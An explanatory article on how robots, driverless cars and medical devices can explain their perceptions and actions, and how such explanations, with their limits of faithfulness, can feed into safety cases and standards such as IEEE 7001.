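# Explanations of what robots, vehicles and medical devices perceive and do, and their use in safety assurance

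## What are explanations of a machine's states and actions, and what is safety assurance?

Driverless cars, warehouse robots and insulin pumps act without waiting for a person to decide. In this field, an explanation tells a person how such a system interprets its situation, or why it did or did not do something. Safety assurance means providing justified confidence that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Explanations are relevant to safety assurance because neural networks now make many of the decisions, and an engineer cannot find the reason for a decision by reading a neural network as they can by reading ordinary program code.

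### One braking car

Take an invented driverless car travelling at 30 km/h along a street. A person steps off the kerb, the car brakes, and its computer stores these values:

| Time (s) | Speed (km/h) | Object ahead | Distance (m) | Predicted path crosses the car's path | Brake command |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 30 | pedestrian | 13.7 | no | 0% |
| 0.2 | 30 | pedestrian | 12.0 | yes | 70% |
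| 0.7 | 19 | pedestrian | 8.6 | yes | 70% |
| 1.2 | 8 | pedestrian | 6.7 | yes | 70% |

The table is an event record, meaning the stored data on states and actions. At 0.2 seconds, a screen in the car could show "pedestrian ahead, 12 metres", which describes the car's state. A system's state is the set of values its software holds and acts on at a given moment about the system and its surroundings, including its operating mode and faults. The screen could also show "braked because the pedestrian's path crosses mine", which explains an action.

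The record contains no reasons for the car's actions. A reader can see that the brake came on when the prediction changed from "no" to "yes", but has to infer that the change caused the braking. Without the prediction column, the reader could not infer even that, and would see only that a car slowed down near a person. According to the IEEE Standards Association's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy*, investigators could learn from the simple recorders in driverless cars what went wrong but not why.

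A statement of a machine's state can be accurate even when the machine has misperceived its surroundings. McDermid, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence explainability*, mention life-size pictures of people in an advert on the side of a bus, which a vision system may classify as pedestrians. If a car braked for the advert and displayed "pedestrian ahead", the message would correctly report the software's classification but misdescribe the street.

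The explanation that a car braked because a pedestrian was walking towards the road claims that one thing caused another. If it is true then, other things being equal, the car would not have braked if the pedestrian had been walking away. *Explanations in Autonomous Driving* (Omeiza, Webb and colleagues, 2021) defines an explanation as a reason, or part of a reason, for an outcome, given in text, speech or pictures. The philosopher David Lewis described explaining an event as giving information about its causal history, and *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension* (Marfil, Bustos and Bandera, 2026) applies this definition to robots. Explanations are selective because the full causal history of even one press of the brake, which includes the camera, the training data and the engineers' choices, is too long to show on a screen.

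A machine's actions include deliberately doing nothing, as when a pump withholds a dose or a robot waits at a door. These cases also need explaining, because an onlooker often cannot tell a waiting robot from one that has broken down.

### Hazards, assurance and safety cases

In the University of York's *Body of Knowledge definitions*, an accident is an unintended event, or sequence of events, that leads to harm. A hazard is a condition of the system that can lead to an accident through a normal course of events. For the braking car, one hazard is moving towards a person the software has not detected, and another is braking hard for no reason when a lorry is close behind. Risk is the severity of a hazard multiplied by its probability, and safety is the degree to which a system is free from that risk. Somebody therefore has to decide how much safety is enough.

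The same glossary defines assurance as "justified confidence in a property", and the word "justified" matters most for explanations. A passenger who has taken two hundred uneventful rides has confidence in the car, and a fluent account of every manoeuvre might well increase it. But neither the rides nor the fluency is much evidence of how the car behaves when a child runs out from behind a van. Explanations contribute to assurance only to the extent that they give someone better grounds for a judgement, and those grounds may count against the car.

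A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Assurance case is the broader term, since the same form of argument can support other properties, such as security. The top-level claim in a safety case must have a defined scope, because "this car is safe" is too vague to argue for. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) lists what the claim should identify for a robot, including the versions of the system and its model, the tasks, the operating conditions and the criteria for acceptable risk.

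An operator is a person who runs or supervises the system while it works, such as a safety driver, a remote assistant or a nurse at an infusion pump. The word can also mean the company that runs a fleet. A regulator is an organisation with the power to make, maintain or enforce rules, such as Britain's Vehicle Certification Agency for cars. An accident investigator's separate job is to find out what happened and recommend how to prevent it from happening again.

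Assurance was difficult before machine learning, but it had a settled method. McDermid and colleagues describe how engineers of conventional critical software write down the safety requirements, refine them at each stage of design and verify the program against them. A team building a learned model instead trains it on data, measures the errors, then adjusts and retrains it, and the finished model may not use features that a person would recognise. McDermid and colleagues expect that assurance of machine learning will probably never reach the rigour of the older standards, and that it may therefore come to rely more on explanation. Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025), in *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, still describe gaps to close before AI-based systems reach the integrity of conventional ones.

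### During or after, "why" or "why not"

People can receive an explanation while the system acts or afterwards, depending partly on how long the explanation takes to compute. McDermid and colleagues applied DeepLIFT, a method that scores how much each input contributed to a neural network's output, to models that predict when a hospital patient can come off a ventilator. Their examples took one to two minutes on a modest computer. That is fast enough for an investigator but too slow to help someone in the invented car, which needs about 1.4 seconds of braking to stop. McDermid and colleagues also doubt that drivers would gain much from explanations in the moment.

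An explanation can also be given before the model makes any particular decision. It then has to describe the model as a whole, and researchers call it global. A local explanation accounts for a single decision.

The wording of a question changes the answer. If a car brakes for a pedestrian, it can cite the pedestrian in answer to "Why did you brake?", which is a plain, or factual, question. The contrastive question "Why did you brake and not steer round?" requires another reason, such as a cyclist in the next lane, because the pedestrian was a reason for doing either. Marfil and colleagues report that people who ask why usually have such a contrast in mind, whether or not they voice it. Yet of the twenty works on driving and robots that Omeiza and colleagues tabulated in 2021, only two offered contrastive explanations, and both came from Omeiza's own group.

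The shortage may be partly because contrastive questions are harder to answer. Marfil and colleagues place them on the top rung of Judea Pearl and Dana Mackenzie's ladder of causal questions. Here, *y* stands for braking and *x* for a pedestrian in the car's path.

- Seeing, *P(y | x)*: how often does the car brake when a pedestrian is in its path? Driving logs can answer this.
- Doing, *P(y | do(x))*: does the car brake if testers push a dummy into its path? This takes an experiment.
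- Imagining, *P(y<sub>x</sub> | x′, y′)*: on an occasion when the path was clear (*x′*) and the car did not brake (*y′*), would it have braked had a pedestrian been there?

The last question is a counterfactual, about what would have happened if something had been different. Nobody can repeat the original moment, but if the car stored the controller's inputs, an engineer can come close by changing one of them and running the same controller on them again.

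### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful if it describes what actually produced the action. It is plausible if a person finds it convincing, whether or not it is faithful.

Suppose the braking car's network had learned to respond to the painted stripes of a crossing, because most pedestrians in its training data were on crossings. The car brakes at the stripes while a person is crossing, and the screen shows "braked because the pedestrian's path crosses mine". Everyone watching would accept this explanation, but an engineer who accepts it will also expect the car to brake for a person on an unmarked road, and it may not. The unfaithful explanation hides this hazard even though the car braked correctly at the crossing.

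The car that stopped for the bus advert is the reverse case. The explanation "Braked because of a pedestrian ahead" is faithful because the car did brake as a result of classifying the advert as a pedestrian, even though no pedestrian was there. An investigator would find such an explanation very useful.

Researchers measure faithfulness and plausibility in different ways. Omeiza and Kunze, in *Explainability*, note that quantitative tests, such as altering the inputs and watching the output, usually check faithfulness, while studies with human participants check whether people find an explanation clear, convincing or reassuring. They add that research on autonomous driving has mostly used human studies. Much of the early evidence on driving explanations therefore concerns plausibility and provides little information about faithfulness. The datasets made this worse because, as Omeiza and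 colleagues point out, most held video of the road and nothing about the vehicle's internal state. A system trained on such data can learn what a person would say about the scene, but it has no information about what the controller was doing.

### Transparency, interpretable models and justification

Transparency is broader than explanation. In *IEEE P7001*, Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021) present a draft standard that defines transparency as the honest transfer of information from a system or its designers to a stakeholder. The information must be relevant to the causes of the system's behaviour and in a form the recipient can use. A carmaker can be transparent by giving a certifier the test results, the source code and the origins of the training data, even if the car never explains an action. It is also possible for a car to explain every action while its maker discloses nothing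 else. The draft standard treats explainability as the part of transparency that is accessible to non-experts.

An interpretable model is one simple enough for a person to follow directly. An example is a short decision tree that tells a car to brake if an object is a pedestrian, its path crosses the car's, and the gap is under 13 metres. Such a model can serve as its own explanation, at least for an engineer, and that explanation is sure to be faithful. Most other techniques add an explanation to a finished model that nobody can follow, often by building a simpler approximation of it. Ward makes this distinction in *Interpretability techniques* but uses different terms, calling a simple model "transparent", a word the IEEE standard uses in another sense. The field's terms are unsettled, so it helps to check which sense an author intends.

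Some researchers hold that only interpretable models should be used for critical decisions. McDermid and colleagues disagree because simple models are often less capable, and perfect explanations don't make up for a car's poor detection of pedestrians. How much capability is lost depends on the task.

An explanation is also different from a justification. The University of York's guidance page *Explainability* lists justifying a decision as its first reason for wanting explanations, ahead of correcting errors, improving performance and discovering what a model has learned. McDermid and colleagues, also at York, are more cautious. They argue that technical methods can show which inputs carried weight, but not that the weighting was right. For example, developers may tune a car to accept many false alarms so that it misses fewer pedestrians. If the car then mistakes an advert for a pedestrian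 and stops, the developers' choice is part of the reason, and they are accountable for it.

### Where the subject came from

By 2019 several researchers and organisations wanted robots to have a button marked "why did you do that?". Koeman, Dennis and colleagues (2019) tried to put this proposal into practice in *The "Why did you do that?" Button*, using software debugging techniques. The Assuring Autonomy International Programme, a partnership between the University of York and the Lloyd's Register Foundation, did much to link explanations to safety assurance. It supported 22 demonstrator projects and has since become the Centre for Assuring Autonomy (Preston, Sujan and Habli).

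The programme drew up a list of "critical barriers", which are problems that could keep safe systems out of use or let unsafe ones into use if left unsolved. One entry in the University of York's *Critical Barriers to Assurance and Regulation (C-BARs)* is about which decisions a system needs to explain to users or regulators, and how it can do so when it makes many decisions every second. The difficulty is already visible in the four rows for the braking car, since nobody wants an explanation of each row and somebody has to choose which ones to explain.

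Sense-Assess-eXplain (SAX), a project led from the Oxford Robotics Institute, addressed that barrier with the programme's support. Gadd, De Martini and colleagues (2020), in *Sense-Assess-eXplain (SAX)*, set out to build vehicles that sense their surroundings in bad weather, assess how well their own sensors are working, and explain both to users, developers and regulators. In their thought experiment, a vehicle is driving off-road when heavy rain begins. It slows down and switches from camera to radar to work out its position. The driver learns that the vehicle slowed because of the rain and slippery ground, while a developer or auditor learns that it switched to radar after a 5% drop in the camera's localisation performance. Both accounts could be true, but they explain different actions, and the driver doesn't learn that the camera's performance had dropped.

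The paper was a plan, and it listed evaluating explanations as one of the open problems. The University of York says the team later drove a research vehicle through a city while an expert driver spoke their thoughts aloud, then used the commentary to work out what good explanations require. The team also generated explanations automatically from driving data. According to Omeiza and Kunze, one such algorithm predicts what a vehicle will do and then explains the prediction. That explanation can be entirely faithful to the predictor and still be wrong about the software that drives the car.

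### Before release, in use and after a failure

A self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, and the University of York uses her death to illustrate the project's purpose. The car might have explained something to its driver before the crash, developers needed information to find the fault, and the authorities needed to know what caused the crash. Explanations have much the same uses in safety work generally.

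Before release, engineers and regulators can use explanations to check a system, and in particular to catch one that does the right thing for the wrong reason, like the car that brakes for stripes. While the system is running, an operator can use them to supervise it and decide whether to step in, perhaps with only seconds to read them. After a failure, investigators can use them to establish the cause. Investigators have more time than operators, but they depend on what the machine stored. For the braking car, they need the column of predictions, which is available only if somebody decided long before the accident to keep it. Priorities also vary with the project. Ward, in *Interpretability requirements*, contrasts a project that must explain accidents afterwards for legal reasons with one that cannot permit any accident and therefore needs, above all, to predict what its model will do.

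## How could an explanation support a safety case?

A safety case starts from one broad claim and divides it into narrower ones until engineers can settle each with evidence. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a claim as a statement about the system that is either true or false, and evidence as material that establishes facts, such as test results. It defines an argument as the reasoning that leads from the evidence to the claim.

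### A claim about stop signs

Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, works through an example for the British standards body BSI. A driverless car uses a learned model to find road signs in camera images. Hawkins starts from the number of stop signs the car may miss per 1,000 miles. The number of frames the car needs and the distance it takes to brake then determine what the model must achieve:

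- It must detect a stop sign on the car's planned path in 95% of frames when the sign is within 80 metres.
- It must keep false detections below a set limit, because a car that stops for no reason invites a rear-end collision.
- It must place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

Each requirement becomes a sub-claim, and test results are the evidence for it. All three requirements concern what the model reports, so the tests do not show which features of an image it relies on. Suppose the model has learned to report a stop sign only when a white line crosses the road beside it, because nearly every sign in the training and test images had one. The model could pass all three tests and then miss a sign at a junction where the line has worn away. The test results support the claim only if real roads resemble the test images in every respect the model relies on, and engineers cannot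 check this until they know what those respects are.

### Where explanations can enter

Before release, an engineer can use an explanation to challenge the safety argument. If the explanation shows that the model relies on the white line, the test results no longer support the safety claim for roads without one. The team must then narrow the claim or retrain the model.

An explanation can also be evidence that the model meets a requirement. The team could add a fourth sub-claim, that the model responds to the sign and not to its surroundings. To support it, they could erase the line from test images and run the model again. *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel, 2024) describes a test of this kind, in which researchers removed a pedestrian from the picture and a driving model's output changed from "stop"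 to "go".

While a car is in use, an explanation can serve as a warning. Researchers at the security company McAfee put a black sticker on the 3 of a 35 mph sign, and a Tesla Model S read the sign as 85 mph and accelerated. Atakishiyev and colleagues suggest that a message such as "The speed limit is 85 mph, accelerating" could prompt a passenger or backup driver to step in. A safety case that relies on such a message also has to include claims about the person that tests of the model cannot support. The message must appear early enough, and the person must read it, realise that the stated limit is wrong and still have time to slow the car.

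After an incident, an explanation can show which assumption failed. Suppose the car in the stop-sign example drives past a sign without stopping. The model may have missed the sign in too many frames, or put it in the wrong place. Or the model may have detected the sign correctly and the car lost it afterward, because the car keeps detected objects in a database of limited size and has to merge or discard some of them. Each fault undermines a different branch of the safety case, so an investigator who can tell the faults apart can identify which evidence is no longer reliable.

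### Who needs an explanation, and when

McDermid and colleagues match explanations to the people who need them. This is an abridged version of their scheme:

| Who | When | Purpose | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator approving a system | Before release | Confidence, compliance | Global |
| Company putting it into service | Before release | Confidence, compliance, improvement | Global |
| Expert user, such as a clinician | With each decision | Confidence, control, challenge | Local and global |
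| End user, such as a car driver | With each decision | Consent, control, challenge | Local |
| Accident investigator | After an incident | Clarity, compliance, improvement | Local and global |

The scheme is based on its four authors' experience with developers, industry and regulators, and they call for studies to test it. The regulator's row makes sense for a safety case, because approving a system means accepting a claim about all its future decisions. Explanations of single decisions cover only a sample of these, just as test drives do.

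York's guidance, by Ward, adds that explanations can help during development by revealing gaps in the training data, informing the choice between models and helping engineers trace the cause of a weakness. In *An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning*, Ward and Habli (2020) fit these uses to successive versions of a safety case. The team writes a preliminary version while it collects data, two interim versions while it trains and verifies the model, and an operational version when it deploys the system.

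McDermid and colleagues' study of ventilator models shows what a regulator could gain from explanations before a model is released. The researchers trained two neural networks of different designs on 1,839 hospital admissions and tested them on 231 others. The networks were right 86.5% and 87.1% of the time, so the test results gave little reason to prefer either.

DeepLIFT's importance scores showed that the first network gave almost no weight to a patient's age, gender or ethnicity, and more weight to things a clinician would consider, such as the depth of the patient's breaths. The second gave more weight to age and gender. A regulator with only the accuracy figures would have had no reason to ask about this difference. The scores do not establish which network is safer. McDermid and colleagues warn that ignoring characteristics such as age and gender rarely removes the risk of bias, and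 a model may also look sound to clinicians because its reasons are familiar.

### An argument about the explanation itself

If a safety case relies on an explanation, somebody has to argue that the explanation is good enough. Ward and Habli offer a reusable argument for this. Its top claim is that a model is "sufficiently interpretable" in its intended context, and it has three main sub-claims:

- **Right method:** the technique explains the right thing and is faithful enough to the model.
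- **Right context:** the explanation reaches the right people, at the right time and in the place where they work.
- **Right format:** those people can understand it.

The argument has been applied to a DeepMind system that diagnoses eye disease from scans. One neural network turns the scan into a map of the tissues, and a second turns the map into a diagnosis. Clinicians see the map alongside each diagnosis. The map is a faithful account of the system's logic because the second network works from it, but it does not explain what happens inside either network. A clinician can spot a badly drawn map, but has less information for catching a wrong diagnosis made from a correct map.

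Faithfulness is probably the hardest part to establish. Ward and Habli cite research on explanations that closely match a model's outputs but can still mislead people. Such explanations do not capture causes, several quite different explanations can match the same outputs equally well, and a small change in the input can produce a very different explanation. A close match to the outputs is therefore not enough to support the first sub-claim.

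### Four combinations of action and explanation

Atakishiyev and colleagues sort explained actions by whether the action was right and whether the explanation was right. The last column of the table below adds how each combination affects a safety argument.

| Action | Explanation | Example | Effect on the argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | The car brakes for a pedestrian, and the explanation cites the pedestrian | Supports the claim, if the reason is a sound one |
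| Right | Wrong | The car turns right, and the explanation gives a reason for turning left | The action still counts as a passed test, but the explanation adds no support and may hide a bad reason |
| Wrong | Right | The car runs a red light, and the explanation reports that it missed the light | Counts against the claim and shows engineers what to repair |
| Wrong | Wrong | The car runs a red light, and the explanation cites a green one | Counts against the claim, but a reader of the log may take the failure for a success |

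The left-turn and green-light examples come from an experiment with Video-LLaVA, a model that answers questions about videos. Atakishiyev and colleagues gave it six driving clips, each 4 to 12 seconds long. It answered ordinary questions about three clips correctly and failed on the other three. In two of the failures the question was misleading, such as "Why is the car making a left turn?" when the car was turning right. Six hand-picked clips can show that such errors happen, but not how often.

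Video-LLaVA had only the video and was not driving any of the cars. A "correct" answer was therefore one that matched the scene, and it could have done so without matching the controller's reasons. For a car that has run a red light, one answer that Atakishiyev and colleagues propose is that the car made a mistake and should have stopped. That is a fair judgement of the action, but it doesn't explain why the car kept going.

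An explanation used in a safety case has to be faithful, meaning that it gives the system's actual reason for acting. A faithful explanation can weaken the case even when the action was right. Suppose a car brakes for a pedestrian at a crossing, but only because it detected the painted stripes. A faithful explanation would cite the stripes, which would weaken the safety case. If the explanation cited the pedestrian instead, it would be wrong, but assessors who couldn't check it would count it as support.

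### An invented test of 1,000 manoeuvres

In this example, which uses invented figures, a car completes 1,000 test manoeuvres correctly, but 50 of them for a wrong reason. Engineers cannot tell those 50 from the 950 sound ones by the test results alone. They use an explainer, a tool that produces an explanation of each manoeuvre, and flag every manoeuvre whose explanation reveals a wrong reason. The explainer exposes 90% of the 50 unsound manoeuvres, but the engineers also mistakenly flag 5% of the sound ones because of its explanations. The second column of figures shows the results if the explainer exposes only 50% of the unsound manoeuvres.

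| | 90% exposed | 50% exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Unsound manoeuvres flagged | 45 | 25 |
| Sound manoeuvres flagged by mistake | about 48 | about 48 |
| Unsound manoeuvres missed | 5 | 25 |
| Sound manoeuvres not flagged | about 902 | about 902 |

With the better explainer, the engineers have about 93 flags to investigate, and roughly half are correct. They can check each flag by replaying the manoeuvre with the suspected cause removed, so false flags take time to check but do little other harm. With the weaker explainer, about a third of the flags are correct, and investigating them may still be worthwhile.

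The unflagged manoeuvres are more of a problem. With the weaker explainer, a team might write in its safety case that the car performed about 927 manoeuvres correctly and for sound reasons. The safety case would then wrongly count 25 unsound manoeuvres, half of all the unsound ones, as support, yet it would look stronger than one citing only the 1,000 passes.

A flag and the absence of a flag also differ in their value as evidence. One way to measure this is to divide how often each occurs in the cases it points to by how often it occurs in the others:

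- A flag, as evidence of a wrong reason: 0.90 / 0.05 = 18 with the better explainer, and 0.50 / 0.05 = 10 with the weaker one.
- No flag, as evidence of a sound reason: 0.95 / 0.10 = 9.5 with the better explainer, and 0.95 / 0.50 = 1.9 with the weaker one.

A ratio of 1 would mean the observation carried no information. With the weaker explainer, a flag is still fairly strong evidence of a fault, but the absence of a flag is only weak evidence that the reason was sound.

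In practice, engineers would have to test their explainer to know whether it exposed 90% or 50% of the unsound cases. They could train a flaw, such as a dependence on painted stripes, into a copy of the model and count how often the explainer exposes it, but real flaws may be harder to expose than planted ones. The missed cases may also share a cause. If all 25 involve striped crossings, they are a single hazard that the explainer cannot reveal, and running more manoeuvres of the same kind would not help.

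### Should engineers use interpretable models instead?

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues against relying on explainers for important decisions. Rudin mainly objects to building a second, simpler model to approximate one that nobody can follow. If the approximation were perfect, it could replace the original, so a separate explanation must be wrong somewhere. When an approximation agrees with the original 90% of the time, its users do not know when it is wrong. They also have two models to troubleshoot instead of one.

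Rudin adds that two models can produce the same outputs from different factors. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts use to predict whether a person will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a simple model that depended on race, then claimed that COMPAS did too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend only on factors such as age and criminal history, which are correlated with race in the data.

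On this view, citing an unvalidated explanation adds no evidence of safety to a safety case, as the invented example illustrates. Rudin recommends using models that people can follow directly. McDermid and colleagues object that such models are often less capable, but Rudin calls it a myth that models must lose performance to be understandable. Three rules based on age and past crimes predicted rearrest as accurately as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. In Rudin's work on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%.

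Both examples use records with meaningful categories, such as a person's age or the details of a cable. Rudin accepts that deep learning has greatly improved computer vision, but argues that designers can build some interpretability into vision models without losing accuracy. The case for interpretable models therefore seems stronger for an insulin pump that works from a few readings than for a car that must find pedestrians in video.

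The claim that explanations must be wrong applies mainly to explanations that approximate a whole model. An engineer can show that a controller would not have braked without the pedestrian by rerunning the controller with the pedestrian removed, which requires no second model. But this explains only one occasion, and a safety case needs to cover many.

The best reply to Rudin is that engineers can use explanations to find faults even if they cannot use them to certify that no faults remain. When an explanation flags a possible fault, engineers can check for it on the controller itself, and once they confirm it, the finding no longer depends on the quality of the explainer. *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2021) similarly concludes that explanation methods are valuable for assurance but insufficient by themselves. After repairing a fault, the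 team still needs to run new tests on the repaired model. If the team only retrains the model until the explainer stops flagging faults, the remaining faults may be the ones the explainer cannot expose.

### Safety-case guidance in 2025 and 2026

Recent guidance gives explanations a modest role. Hawkins's example applies ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), which specifies properties that developers can use to argue that an AI system poses no unreasonable risk. The example's stop-sign requirements all concern detection performance.

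In a 2026 paper, the European Union's aviation safety agency, EASA, lists AI assurance and "transparency and explainability" as separate themes but advises authorities to consider them together. Assurance covers evidence that the system works safely and reliably, including robustness tests and performance monitoring. Explainability covers the information that users, organisations and authorities need to understand the system. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* reports that EASA's proposed rules address explainability, technical robustness, risk mitigation and human oversight.

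Others would put explanations inside the safety case. *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* (2025) proposes this for clinical safety cases in Britain's National Health Service. Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 studies and include causal or explanatory arguments among their five types of argument, and "mechanistic" evidence among their seven kinds of evidence. However, they write that people cannot interpret the inner workings of a large neural network as a set of causes or mechanisms, and they see developers moving towards arguments based on what a system does. Developers may therefore have few explanations of a large network's workings to include in a safety case.

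Lee and colleagues also note that retraining or fine-tuning a model can invalidate earlier evidence, and this applies to explanations as much as to test results. McDermid and colleagues suggest that explanations of critical decisions could help keep a safety case up to date after release. For example, engineers could check whether the stop-sign model detects signs on real roads for the same reasons it did in testing, and revise the safety case if it does not.

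## What should an explanation contain, and for whom?

An engineer who maintains a safety case wants to know which features a model relies on, while a nurse who finds a robot blocking a corridor wants to know whether to wait or push it aside. The same event can therefore call for several explanations, and designers have to decide in advance what the robot must store for each.

### A delivery robot stops in a corridor

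In a hypothetical example, a hospital robot is carrying blood samples to the laboratory. Its front camera has been blurry since 14:12, so its software has cut its top speed to 0.8 metres per second. At 14:32:06.5 the software rates a shape on the floor 1.8 metres ahead, actually a laundry bag, as 35% likely to be a person, up from 10% a moment earlier. The robot brakes and comes to rest 0.6 seconds later. A porter is pushing an empty bed close behind, and at 14:32:07.9 the bed runs into the robot. Nobody is hurt, but the bump locks the robot's brakes until a technician releases them.

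An explanation could include any of these eight things:

| Content | What it describes | In the corridor |
|---|---|---|
| Operating mode and faults | State | Reduced-speed mode; blurry front camera |
| What the robot perceived, and how certainly | State | A shape 1.8 m ahead, 35% likely to be a person |
| Goal | Reason for an action | Deliver the samples |
| Rule or limit | Reason for an action | Stop within 2 m of anything at least 20% likely to be a person |
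| Rejected alternatives | Actions not taken | Pass on the left, where the gap is 0.7 m and the robot needs 0.9 m |
| Predicted outcome | State (a forecast in the software) | Contact with the shape in about 2 seconds without braking |
| What the robot will do next | Future action | Stay still until a technician releases the brakes |
| Request to a person | The person's action | Check whether someone is lying ahead |

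Knowing a robot's current **mode and faults** helps people judge how far to rely on it for the moment, but they seldom ask about either directly. Love, Gebellí and colleagues (2026), in their paper on *HEXAR*, a system for explaining modular robots, point out that users ask why the robot did not go to the kitchen rather than why its position estimate failed. Designers therefore have to connect a fault, such as a blurry camera, to the question a user asks, such as a nurse's question about why the robot stopped.

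An explanation of what the machine **perceived** should state how certain the software was. If the software rated a shape 35% likely to be a person, "person ahead" would hide that it considered a person less likely than not. The percentage is informative only if it is calibrated, meaning that about 35% of the shapes with that rating are people. The explanation may be investigators' only source for what was in front of the machine. Omeiza and colleagues cite the "Molly problem" from the International Telecommunication Union, in which an empty self-driving vehicle hits a girl crossing a road alone, with no eyewitnesses.

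The goal explains why the robot was in the corridor but not why it stopped, since the goal would have been the same had the robot driven on. The rule comes closer to explaining the stop. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022) gives a worked example of a rover that inspects a nuclear waste store. An inspector asks why the rover can't go to a certain point, and the answer is that its map places the point closer to a waste drum than the rover may go. The inspector learns how the software applies the limit without having to send the rover near the drum.

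**Rejected alternatives** answer contrastive questions such as "Why didn't it go round?" They are easy to get wrong. For example, a program could correctly calculate afterwards that the gap on the left was too narrow, but that would not be the reason for stopping if the planner had never considered the gap.

**The predicted outcome** can reveal what the software left out. For example, the corridor robot's forecast covered the shape ahead but not the bed behind. **The next action** and **the request** are the parts a bystander can use immediately, because they show whether the robot is waiting or needs help.

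### Asking people what they want to know

Requirements elicitation means learning from the people who will depend on a system what it must do. Luckcuck and colleagues want a representative sample of every group whose trust in the system will depend on its explanations. In their main example, *Should AI Systems in Nuclear Facilities Explain Decisions the Way Humans Do?*, Taylor, Jay and colleagues (2022) presented 16 nuclear stakeholders with scenarios, asked what information they would want, and compared the answers with the way people explain things. Scenarios suit a field where real incidents are rare. Sixteen people can raise needs that the designers missed, but they are too few to show how common each need is.

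Studies of household robots have larger samples. *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?* (Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,893 questions from 100 people. Each participant watched four or five short videos of robots doing housework and read two reports of a robot's day. They wrote what they would want to ask the robot and rated each question's importance from 1 to 5.

The largest group of questions, 21.4%, were about details of what the robot had done, such as the temperature at which it cooked the food. Another 12.6% were about what else it could do. Only 9.8% were why-questions, the type that most research on explainable robots addresses, and these had the second-lowest average importance of the 12 categories. Participants gave the highest ratings to questions about what the robot would do if something went wrong and how it made sure its actions were correct.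 Novices asked more about plain facts, while people experienced with robots asked more about difficult situations and how the robot made decisions.

These results probably understate the value of "why" to someone facing a stopped robot. The videos were clips from developers' demonstrations, averaging 35 seconds, and contained little that would puzzle viewers. Wachowiak and colleagues list errors, uncertainty and poor performance among the situations in which users demand explanations. In *When Do People Want an Explanation from a Robot?*, 186 participants watched 16 videos of seven kinds of situation, from successful interactions to errors and tasks beyond the robot's ability, and said whether and how the robot should communicate afterwards.

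People also want different explanations depending on what they have just seen. In *Reasons People Want Explanations After Unrecoverable Pre-Handover Failures* (2020), 372 people saw a Baxter robot fail to hand over a cup. They didn't know that the cup was slightly out of the robot's reach. The study had six versions, which differed in how the robot moved and whether it shook its head. Participants wanted an explanation in all six, but they wanted different things explained. They wanted to know why the robot had disobeyed when it shook its head without moving its arm, and they asked about its earlier behaviour when it did nothing at all.

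In *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025) tested the timing and content of explanations. Their 33 participants, all from academic institutions, read up to six scenarios in which a kitchen robot did something unexpected. In one, a user asks the robot to load cups into the dishwasher, and it goes to open the dishwasher before collecting any cups. Each extra point of surprise on a five-point scale multiplied the odds of wanting an explanation by 3.3. If half the participants wanted one at a given level of surprise, about 77% would want one at the next level up.

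Participants also rated six kinds of explanation for usefulness, from 1 to 5:

| Explanation | Mean rating |
|---|---|
| The facts that decided the action | 4.38 |
| Those facts plus an unnecessary further action | 4.06 |
| An extensive list of the robot's current beliefs | 3.88 |
| An extensive list of its current intentions | 3.34 |
| Its overall goal | 1.59 |
| The action alone | 1.53 |

The low score for goals is surprising because Luckcuck and colleagues cite two earlier studies, with 30 and 38 participants, in which people often preferred explanations that mention the goal. Wang's participants already knew the goal from the task description in each scenario, so repeating it added no information. A nurse who meets the delivery robot by chance doesn't know what it is carrying, which may affect what the nurse does next.

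Ratings like these measure plausibility, not faithfulness, but they are a better basis for a design than the designers' own judgment, which much of the driving research has relied on. Omeiza and colleagues recorded how researchers chose the explanations in twenty works on driving and robots. In twelve, the researchers relied only on guidelines from their own experience, and in the other eight they drew at least partly on user studies.

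Omeiza and colleagues also sort the people who need explanations of a driverless vehicle into three classes: end users, including pedestrians and cyclists; developers and technicians; and regulators, auditors, investigators and insurers. They took these groups from earlier literature. The classes are a useful checklist of people to consult, but consulting them is still necessary.

### IEEE 7001: separate levels for separate groups

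The engineering body IEEE published a standard based on such differences in March 2022, Winfield, Watson and colleagues' *IEEE Standard for Transparency of Autonomous Systems* (2022), known as IEEE 7001. In their 2021 account of the draft, Winfield and colleagues describe a scale from 0 (no transparency) to 5 for each of five groups: users, the public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers with expert witnesses. An assessor checks whether the feature that a level requires is present or absent. These are the draft's levels for robots, in short form:

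| Level | Users | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A manual on how the robot behaves in different circumstances | A recorder that can play back the robot's surroundings before and during an accident |
| 2 | An interactive version of the manual | A time-stamped log of sensor inputs, user commands and movements |
| 3 | A "why did you just do that?" function | A log in a standard format that also holds high-level decisions |
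| 4 | A "what would you do if…?" function | A log that also holds the reasons for those decisions |
| 5 | Not defined | Tools for visualising the log |

The levels for investigators are cumulative, but a designer can give users the interactive guide without the manual. For the public, level 1 requires a machine to say that it is a machine, and higher levels add warnings and information about the data it collects. Certifiers start with documents on how the maker tested the system against its specification and its purpose. At higher levels, they may also need the source code and everything required to repeat the tests.

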